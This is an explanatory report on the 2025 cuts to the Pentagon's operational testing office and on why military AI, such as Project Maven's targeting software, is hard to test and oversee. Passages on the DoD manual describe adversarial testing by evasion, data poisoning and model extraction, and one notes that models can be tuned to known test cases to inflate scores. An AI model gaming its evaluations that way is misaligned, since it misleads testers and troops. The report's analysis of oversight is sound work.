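According to Jones's summary, the memo allowed the office 30 civilians, including one senior executive, and up to 15 military staff. Everyone else was to go on administrative leave within seven days, and contractor support was to end by the same deadline. The director could ask the deputy secretary for new contracts only after a further 60 days.

The contractors may have mattered as much as the staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine put their number between 100 and 200. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that analysed test results for the office and managed the department's store of raw test data. Kendall, who was open to a smaller office, said its contractors had skills that other parts of the Secretary's staff could not easily get.

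The Pentagon said the decision would remove redundancy, return the office to the role the law intended, and show "greater trust" in the services and the combatant commands. But the office's work was redundant only if the services would test as thoroughly without it. William LaPlante, who ran acquisition under President Biden, doubted they would. He told the magazine that the Air Force's test agency might lack the influence to get a fault fixed, whereas the testing office's reports reached Congress and the press.

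Other critics suspected a different motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project, had helped trigger the decision. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the testing office, summed up the suspicion as "No testers, no failures." The memo itself gives only the efficiency argument, and a general preference for speed would also explain the cut.

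### Counting the cut

Published figures for the cut differ because sources count different things and, in one case, because a news report misread the numbers. GAO audited the reorganisation between January and June 2026 and took its figures from the office's records. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds GAO's count of filled posts. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* counts programmes more narrowly.

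| What the figure counts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 had someone in them | 30 in June 2025; 45 in January 2026 | GAO, Breaking Defense |
| Civilian staff, in an account of the memo | 118 | 30 | Jones |
| Civilian and military staff together | About 94 | 46 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| All programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 | GAO |
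| Programmes under operational-test oversight only | 251 | 152 | POGO |

The figure of 46 fits GAO's count because it adds 15 military staff and a senior executive to the 30 civilians. The figure of 94 is too low to fit, since the office had more than 94 civilians alone, and it may come from an older or narrower tally. By GAO's numbers, which are more reliable, the office lost about seven in ten of its civilians, while many early reports said half.

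The two counts of programmes are compatible. The second is smaller because a programme can stay on the oversight list for live-fire testing after the office stops overseeing its operational tests. Breaking Defense reported that the list held 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90, but GAO's table shows that 173 were left after the removals. The office therefore dropped 92 of 265 programmes, about a third rather than half.

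The office dropped some of these programmes for reasons other than lack of staff. According to Military Times, its reasons included finished testing, cancelled or merged programmes, and its own judgement that oversight was no longer necessary. The list had been longer in 2010, at 348 programmes, but it stayed between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024, so ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain a fall of 92 in one year. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reported that the XM7, the Army's new rifle, was one of the programmes that lost operational-test oversight. The Army can still test the rifle, but without the office's supervision.

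The cut also affected some units more than others. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the land warfare unit shrank from 19 posts to 5 and the air warfare unit from 14 to 6. The cyber unit was almost back to its old size, with 9 posts instead of 10. Six rounds of redundancy notices went out between June and October 2025, until a temporary budget law halted such cuts across the government in November.

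### What GAO recorded and what the staff feared

GAO's audit found that the work stoppage on the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. During that time, the remaining action officers were trying to take over programmes from colleagues who had left, without access to the Institute for Defense Analyses' central data store. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes, and its senior-executive deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services. Action officers without supervisory rank took on the deputies' duties alongside their own.

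GAO concluded that the reductions limit how many programmes the office can oversee and how closely, which follows almost directly from the numbers.

The more alarming findings come from action officers, who told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. They said that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Electronic warfare was one area where expertise had run short. These are informed opinions from people who do the work, but they had just watched colleagues lose their jobs, which may have influenced their views. Several later accounts, including the letter from Warren's office, attribute the warning to GAO itself, but GAO's published summary attributes it to the officers.

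Military Times noted that GAO had not confirmed any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops undetected. This is only mildly reassuring because a smaller testing office would find fewer such cases. A fault that testers don't look for may stay unknown until soldiers encounter it in combat.

Nothing published so far supports the other side's prediction either, that a smaller testing office would get weapons to troops sooner. In its 2026 assessment of major weapons, GAO expected the 12-year average delivery time to get longer, because programmes were keeping delivery dates that were hard to believe. However, one year is too short to judge a policy aimed at 12-year programmes.

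### The middle tier gap

The cuts may affect the middle tier pathway most. The law requires the testing office to oversee major programmes but does not name middle tier efforts, so the office chooses which of those to put on its oversight list. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more middle tier efforts.

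Large programmes also use the middle tier pathway. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive middle tier programmes, an average of more than $2 billion each. GAO found that the total grew mainly because more of the largest and longest programmes were using the pathway.

Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not say it had found a service doing so. The figure of 15 is a single count taken after the cut, so it cannot show how many the office would have covered with its old staff. Many small prototypes may not need a Pentagon-level reviewer. Even so, an office with 45 civilian posts has little room to add programmes that the law does not require it to oversee, and a service in a hurry has good reason to choose a route that may let it avoid the office's oversight.

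GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress whether the law should explicitly require some form of oversight for middle tier and classified programmes. It also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, so that testers would not lose access again if one contract ended.

### The new director and the unanswered questions

Carroll Quade, previously the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, ran the office from the day after the memo until March 2026. Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025) reported that the Senate approved Amy Henninger as director in December 2025, in a 53–43 vote on a long list of nominees. She took over on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *Directors, Past and Present*.

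Henninger had previously worked at the testing office and shares some of the reformers' aims. Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reported that at her hearing in July 2025 she promised to press for speed and automation wherever possible, but not at the expense of live testing. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation* reported that she also favoured integrating developmental and operational testing, which is close to what the Defense Science Board and GAO had urged. But POGO noted that she declined to commit to accepting Congress's requests to oversee particular programmes. The office cut its operational-test list on the day of her hearing, months before she took charge.

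GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the under secretary for research and engineering planned to revise testing policy with the director by the end of the year. By June, in response to an inquiry from Congress, the testing office was analysing whether its workforce matched its workload. Military Times reported a plan to turn the improvised deputy jobs into senior supervisory posts, which would restore some continuity but not the executive rank that the former deputies held.

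Congress has resisted the cuts, with limited results. The defence act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, including money for federally funded research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. An instruction accompanying the 2026 spending law gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not delivered the report by May 2026.

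On 12 August Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, sent Hegseth 26 questions and urged him to reverse the cuts. They asked who had calculated the $300 million saving, how much the loss of staff had shortened the oversight list, and whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes to remove from it. They also protested that the office had taken its annual reports off its public website. They gave him until 26 August to answer. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published five days after that deadline, mentions no reply.

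## Why is AI harder to test than other military equipment?

The testing office shrank while the services were buying more AI, which needs more testing than most of the equipment the office has evaluated since 1983. When engineers test a gun, they can use physics to predict how it will perform between the conditions they tried. If it fires at minus 20 degrees and at plus 40, it will almost certainly fire at 10. They can't safely make the same inference about recognition software, because it tells a tank from a tractor using patterns learned from training images, not a rule that someone wrote. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI warns that such models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

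### Why a good test result may not last

Comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components, according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a manual from the Pentagon's developmental testing office (DTE&A). Suppose testers describe the scenes that a tank-spotting drone might meet by ten conditions, such as light, weather and camouflage, with five settings for each. That gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. The manual suggests combinatorial testing, which covers the interactions between conditions systematically. A plan that includes every pair of settings needs fewer than a hundred trials. But combinatorial testing covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

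The connections between a model and the rest of the machine create more cases to test. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a trial in which a robotic boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while under tow. It turned, capsized the boat towing it and headed for the captain in the water. A test of the navigation software alone would not have revealed that danger.

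Test conditions must also resemble those in which troops will use the system. Machine-learning software can perform much worse on inputs unlike its training data, even when a person would see no important difference. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains how testing can add to the problem. Developers might train a targeting model on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each failure. The adjustments gradually fit the model to European conditions, and it may get worse in places where they don't test it.

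Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, shows how much an AI model's performance can drop in a new setting. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven, says that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. American teams gathered new satellite images and pressed contractors to retrain the models overnight.

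An enemy can make recognition software fail by changing how a target looks, but cannot make a gun jam that way. The software's failure rate therefore depends on who chooses the inputs. Suppose a certain net hides a tank from the software, and one tank in 10,000 happens to carry it. Random trials will rarely expose the weakness, but an enemy who discovers it can put the net on every tank.

Updates can also make earlier test results unreliable. The Army changed the M16's gunpowder after troops had tried out the rifle, and nobody had to repeat the trials. AI developers routinely make changes after testing. Retraining can alter any of a model's internal numbers, so a version that is better at finding camouflaged tanks may be worse at telling buses from lorries. Testers therefore cannot limit the retest to the part that changed. According to the manual, even training twice on the same data can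 produce different models.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that AI updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years". He contrasted this with older Air Force command software, which received upgrades every couple of years, leaving time for a full sequence of tests. He did not think freezing an AI system's software would help, because the system becomes less effective in a war as the enemy learns to counter it.

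### Output with no answer key

Testers can check whether an AI system has correctly spotted a tank in a picture, but two competent officers may disagree about whether a language model's plan to cross a river is any good. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* contrasts judging such plans with SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software faults and evaluators can put a price on each repair. A military plan has to balance risk to the troops against risk to the mission while the intelligence keeps changing.

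CSIS, a Washington think tank, searched a large collection of research papers and found that the number of studies benchmarking language models grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. CSIS proposes judging models as an army judges junior staff officers, by how well they interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity. This would give evaluators a familiar standard, but an army gets to know an officer over years, and a model's blind spot, unlike an officer's, can appear in every headquarters at once.

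AI models can fail even on simple factual questions. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the range is so wide that one model's score is a poor guide to another's.

### Operators who trust too much or too little

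Testing decision-support software also means testing the people who use it. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former directors of the testing office, warn in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that without rigorous testing, users may distrust AI when it works and rely on it when it doesn't.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson recalled that Maven's first users, in Somalia, distrusted the software. It examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Test pilots reacted in a similar way to an AI dogfighter from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The AI had beaten a human pilot in simulation, partly through unusual manoeuvres. When it tried them in a real aircraft, the safety pilots switched it off, so the flights did not establish whether the manoeuvres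 were dangerous or only unfamiliar.

Other users trust AI too easily. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Misplaced trust in automation also contributed to Patriot missile batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

A trial in which operators have plenty of time will overstate how many errors they would catch in a war, where the speed of AI makes careful review harder. Language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026). Spending five minutes checking each of 5,000 targets would take 417 hours, or about 52 people working eight-hour shifts.

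### How many trials are enough?

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on any one trial. The chance that it succeeds is 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose testers want to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A system that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would get through *n* trials with probability 0.99^*n*, and a worse system would do so less often. Testers therefore choose *n* so that this probability is no more than 5 per cent:

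0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure. At that confidence level, a system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or more would pass at most one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the failure rate the system must stay below.

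*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives Safety Integrity Levels as an example of the limits that engineers set for safety-critical systems. The levels run from 1, the loosest, to 4, the strictest, and each has a range for how often a system may fail when it has to act. The table below gives the number of trials needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system's failure rate is below the upper limit of each range.

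| Level | Must fail less often than | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The last column adds the probability of exactly one failure, so the condition becomes (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05. Allowing for a single failure raises the number of trials required by more than half. The plan must allow for that failure from the start. If testers plan 299 trials, see one failure and only then decide to continue to 473, the system has two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would then pass in 7.6 per cent of cases instead of 5.

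Good systems can also fail these tests. Software that fails once in 200 uses has half the failure rate that Level 2 allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

Testers have to start counting trials again after each update, because *p* applies to only one version of the model. Earlier results can still suggest where to look for trouble, but they do not prove anything about the new version's failure rate. If a new model arrives every three months, testers working to Level 4 need to run about 330 trials a day, and they finish just as the next model replaces the one they have tested. A computer can easily process that many stored images in a day, but no brigade can stage that many realistic encounters with tanks.

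The calculation also assumes that testers can't use one trial's result to predict the next, which is doubtful for software. Rifles differ slightly from one another, but 300 drones running the same model will all misread the same tank. Running an unchanged recognition model on the same image again normally gives the same answer, so it adds no evidence. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, but they may amount to little more than one trial.

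Statisticians can correct for correlation between test results. Suppose testers collect ten images of each of 30 tanks, and results for the same tank have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 images then carry about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent trials. If the software gets all 300 right, testers have shown a failure rate below about 5 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent trials would have shown. This correction does not account for an enemy who deliberately chooses the hardest images.

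### What the Maven comparison tells

When nobody has set an acceptable failure rate, testers often compare a system with people. In the best-known military example, from 2024, Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The figures most likely come from Manson's journalism. She told Hendrix that she visited the corps in about 2023, saw an unclassified demonstration of Maven and then published a magazine article.

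The figures predate the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces used Maven together with a language model, and the software has probably improved since. But in August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry still called them the most recent public test data.

The comparison did help commanders judge whether to replace the analysts with the software. In 2024, they could have expected the change to produce 24 more errors for every 100 objects. The software's score of 60 per cent would have been hard to interpret without the human score, because nobody can identify the objects in some images.

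A single accuracy score doesn't show how many objects the software was tested on. If there were only 50, a score of 60 per cent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 45 and 74 per cent. The score also doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms. If a drone scans 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them tanks, software that never reports a tank is 98 per cent accurate but useless for finding tanks. The Department of Defense's manual therefore also lists precision, the share of alerts that are right, and recall, the share of real targets that the software finds.

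*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections for someone to reject. A system can also identify an object correctly but get its location wrong. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven's targeting images in Ukraine were off by as much as 50 metres.

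Comparing software with a human can also make the software look less useful than it is. Just before one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. The software found him in less than a second when the Maven team later ran the same video through it. If the 2024 errors were independent of each other, at least one of them, the software or the analyst, would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, although the analyst would still have needed to know when to believe the software.

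CSIS suggests a better comparison, which it calls an uplift study. Evaluators give people the same task with and without the AI and measure how much the result changes. For Maven, that would mean comparing analysts who use the software with analysts who don't, under the time pressure of a real operation.

### What the Pentagon's manual requires

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. The testing office, DOT&E, still listed it on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* in July 2026, though the overhaul of testing policy announced in March could replace it.

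The manual requires testers to evaluate the model both on its own and inside the complete system. They must consider how compressing a model to fit a drone's small computer can change its behaviour. If a system contains several models, the test plan has to cover each one and their combined results.

Test plans must also say when and how often developers retrain a model, including during the tests, and what retesting follows. Testers may enlarge the independent set of images over time, though the manual does not require this. To judge whether the testing is adequate, testers can measure how much the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match the conditions troops will face.

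Live-fire testing is different for AI. Testers must try to fool the model with specially designed inputs (evasion) and corrupt the data it relies on (data poisoning). They must also probe the model with queries and try to extract information from it.

The manual requires testers to check directly whether operators trust the system too much. Testers must find out whether operators can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they notice strange behaviour and react to it in time.

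However, the manual sets no general pass mark or number of trials and leaves performance targets to each programme's requirements, so a programme could follow every step and still accept a weak standard. The manual also excludes generative AI, which is a bigger gap now than in 2024 because language models have become part of targeting. It does tell testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault typical of those models, but gives no procedure for measuring them.

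### Testing that continues after fielding

A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that testers run on every new version to check whether anything has stopped working. It is the least demanding way to test frequent updates, and according to the manual, testers should automate such work as far as possible. But the suite covers only problems somebody already knows about. If developers see the cases, they may also tune the model to them, as in the European example, and raise the score without improving performance in the field.

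Simulation lets testers try rare or dangerous situations thousands of times, but its value depends on how accurately it represents the sensors, the enemy and the crew. DARPA's simulated dogfights, for example, did not predict that the pilots would switch the system off.

Runtime monitoring checks a system while troops use it. The manual calls for detecting data drift (a gradual change in the inputs) early and for supporting automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version. If software fails once in 100 uses and a monitor catches nine failures in ten, only one use in 1,000 leads to an undetected failure. But the monitor must not miss the same things the model does. It may detect that an image is unlike the training data, but it can't catch the mistake if a tractor looks just like the tanks in that data.

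With staged fielding, a few units get the new version first. Schmidt and Guertin recommend small updates that run alongside proven systems, in a "controlled and reversible way". A unit that checks 50 detections a day against what was really there can collect 299 results in six days, but many will come from the same terrain and won't be independent. The first units also take on more risk than the rest.

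Shanahan would go further and move some testing to the units themselves. He asks whether every update in a war has to go back to a central test facility, and he imagines soldiers with a special qualification, like Top Gun graduates. Units know their terrain and enemy in more detail than any test range can reproduce. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps have already worked closely with technology companies to develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. But soldiers who have helped to build a tool may want it to succeed, and a unit under fire has little time for a careful trial, so testing at unit level works best as an addition to independent testing.

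### Safety thresholds and the cost of delay

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that the rush to adopt AI weakens safety thresholds that have governed military equipment since the Cold War. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that engineers should estimate how much harm a technology might do and a democratic society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the accepted risks of everyday life. Nobody has agreed on a similar limit for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have introduced looser standards and justified them by the race with China.

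Engineers traditionally use "safety case" to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or a setting. They make the same complaint about general benchmarks. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design, and no test covers vehicles in general.

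The opposing argument is that people also die when military AI is delayed. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team, quoted by Kraus, later wrote that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another team member, discussing a friendly-fire incident, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

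The Kabul claim is impossible to verify, and the 2024 figures contradict the second claim, at least for identifying objects. The shepherd example is better evidence, because the Maven team ran the same video through the software. But faster targeting can lead to more strikes. If one strike in ten is a mistake, 1,000 strikes produce 100 mistakes. If better software cuts the rate to one in 25 but commanders carry out 5,000 strikes, there are 200 mistakes. Whether AI saves lives depends on its accuracy and on how commanders use the extra speed.

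Schmidt and Guertin question whether less testing saves time at all, since commanders hesitate to use systems whose limits they don't know.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue persuasively that someone should set the acceptable failure rate before the test, because officials who already want a system can find reasons to accept almost any result afterwards. They also reject human performance as a yardstick, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That concern is serious, but the argument is less convincing. If the existing process also kills civilians, a decision to keep it needs the same scrutiny as a decision to replace it. In 2024 the human analysts were wrong 16 per cent of the time, so they too would have failed to meet even Level 1. A limit on wrongful strikes, covering the whole process from image to attack, would make more sense than a limit on errors in each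 identification.

Their historical claim is also only partly proven. They show that companies offer vaguer standards than safety engineers do, but they do not identify a numerical threshold that the Pentagon has lowered. Later events fit their warning better. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) prioritizes speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it calls for adopting leading commercial models within 30 days of release and lets a new board waive testing requirements that are not in statute. If a new model arrived every month, testing each one to Level 4 would take about 1,000 trials a day.

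The sensible risk threshold depends on how the AI is used. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, worries that the Pentagon will slow itself down by treating personnel software like a weapon. Even for weapons, the threshold varies. On a podcast with Bateman, Manson said planners expect to tolerate more recognition errors in a closed-off area of the Pacific, where civilian ships have had time to leave, than in a city. That is already a risk threshold, but nobody has published a number for it, and no legislature has voted on it.

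## Who tests the Pentagon's AI today?

At least seven bodies share the job of judging whether a military AI system is fit to use. Those most independent of the buyers are short of staff or have no authority over military systems. Testing time may also shrink, because since January 2026 the Pentagon has wanted to be able to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

### From the vendor to the Commerce Department

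The company that builds a model tests it first. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon relies on these companies' benchmarks instead of owning the methods and equipment to run its own, an arrangement they call "rent-a-bench". A vendor knows its model better than anyone else, but it may lose a sale if it reports bad results. The Pentagon also has more to check since May 2026, when it raised the number of companies that may supply frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, one would arrive about every 11 days.

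A programme office can demand more evidence in its contract if its staff know what to ask for. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of a GAO study, reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. GAO has also found that Pentagon policy does not require buyers to collect lessons from earlier AI purchases, so each office may have to learn for itself, for example, which contract terms on data rights or testing work.

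The service test agencies run the operational tests, and each service decides what counts as enough evidence. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, points out that the services have no joint standard for sample sizes, statistical methods or attacks to try on a model. If the Air Force certified software that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would start again and wouldn't even be required to read the Air Force's results. They would need some new tests anyway, because ships differ from aircraft. But the services also label their data differently, so testers may have to reformat it first.

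The testing office, which is above the agencies, lost most of its civilian posts in 2025. Kane and Chaudhry add that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

The Chief Digital and AI Office sets the department's AI policy. Its Responsible AI division is named after the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in October 2026, officials said the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers. Testing conflicts with faster adoption whenever a test delays a system. The office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its chief reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

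Autonomous weapons need a further review by senior officials under Directive 3000.09. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal commentary on the annual defence act, explains that a weapon needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to control every shot. The reviewers run no tests themselves and depend on evidence that others collect.

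The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the 2025 act, the department must then notify Congress within 30 days, giving an unclassified explanation and the waiver's expected duration. The directive applies to weapons, so it would cover a drone that chose and struck tanks by itself but not software that only suggests targets to a person. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, and its details may have changed since.

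The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is outside the Pentagon, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays by former officials, that the Biden administration sent frontier models to the institute for testing and that companies took part voluntarily. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry described the center's guidance on automated benchmarking of language models as still a draft.

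The table grades the seven bodies on the four kinds of independence. The grades are judgements about each body's position in 2026, not official ratings.

| Body | Organisational | Financial | Technical | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None | None | None: it judges its own model | Weak: it decides what to disclose beyond its contract |
| Programme office | None | None | Weak: it often needs the vendor's data and experts | Weak: its findings go up the buying chain |
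| Service test agency | Strong | Weak: the programme pays for the tests | Moderate: it can withhold test data from the vendor but may not see inside the model | Moderate: it answers to the head of its service |
| Testing office | Strong | Moderate: it has its own budget, but programmes pay for the tests | Moderate: it lost staff and contractors in 2025 | Strong: Congress receives its reports on major programmes |
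| Chief Digital and AI Office | Weak: it also promotes adoption | Moderate: it does not depend on one programme's money | Weak: its Responsible AI division has few staff | Weak: it reports through an under secretary |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Moderate: the acquisition chief is one of the reviewers | Strong | Weak: it relies on other people's evidence | Moderate: Congress learns of waivers |
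| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Strong | Strong | Moderate: it depends on companies' cooperation | Moderate: it has no formal role in Pentagon decisions |

An independent tester is of little use if it never examines the system. The law requires the testing office to oversee major programmes, but a language model that the department rents from a company may not count as one. The Commerce Department's centre has no right to examine military systems.

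### Thirty days and a board that can waive tests

Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Its best-known rule requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a schedule with vendors that "enables" the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The rule is less absolute than many accounts suggest, because commanders do not have to switch to every new model. However, the strategy makes this speed a primary criterion for buying models and sets aside no part of the 30 days for testing.

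The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with security approvals, contracting rules and hiring rules. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The board cannot waive the laws on operational and live-fire testing, but most requirements written specifically for AI are department policy. They include the department manual's instructions to testers to keep an independent set of images and to check whether operators trust a system too much. As the strategy is worded, the board could waive either instruction. It does not have to publish its decisions under the strategy. The under secretary also oversees the Chief Digital and AI Office, so one official is responsible for removing barriers and for the office that writes AI safeguards.

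The strategy contains no section on assurance. It tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed and cycle time in its priority AI projects. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects the mission. Only the measure of mission impact could reveal that a popular model gives wrong answers, and only if somebody checks the answers. The only quality benchmark the strategy requires is for "model objectivity", which it connects with keeping ideological "tuning" out of models.

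Like testing, security approval is an obstacle to a 30-day schedule. Before software can run on a military network, an official must formally accept the security risk by granting an authority to operate. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Kane and Chaudhry say a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months and cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported a wait under six months. Even Courtney's estimate is at least three times the 30-day target.

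Kane and Chaudhry want the department to grant provisional security approvals and monitor the software continuously, since a model may be obsolete before its paperwork is finished. They would keep the separate test of whether the model does what the vendor claims. Granting security approvals provisionally is a good way to save time, because a commander can't learn from a security approval how often the software mistakes a bus for a tank.

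### What Memorandum 11 requires

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military and gives assurance much more space than the January strategy does. Assurance is one of its four "pillars", beside adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, and accountability. AI must have four properties:

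| Property | Meaning in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | It keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it |

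Testers could work with these definitions, but the memorandum gives no numbers for them. It gave the director of national intelligence and the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard testing methods for White House review. The deadline was 3 October 2026. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it.

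Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz connect the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract limits on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. As a side effect, the clause should stop a vendor from quietly replacing the version that testers approved.

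The memorandum does not set a one-month deadline for deploying new models, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it does. It asks for advanced models "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy. Their complaint that no office is responsible for assurance is better founded, but the memorandum does assign people to write the methods and a joint assurance strategy. It does not say who will run the tests or what result should keep a model out of service.

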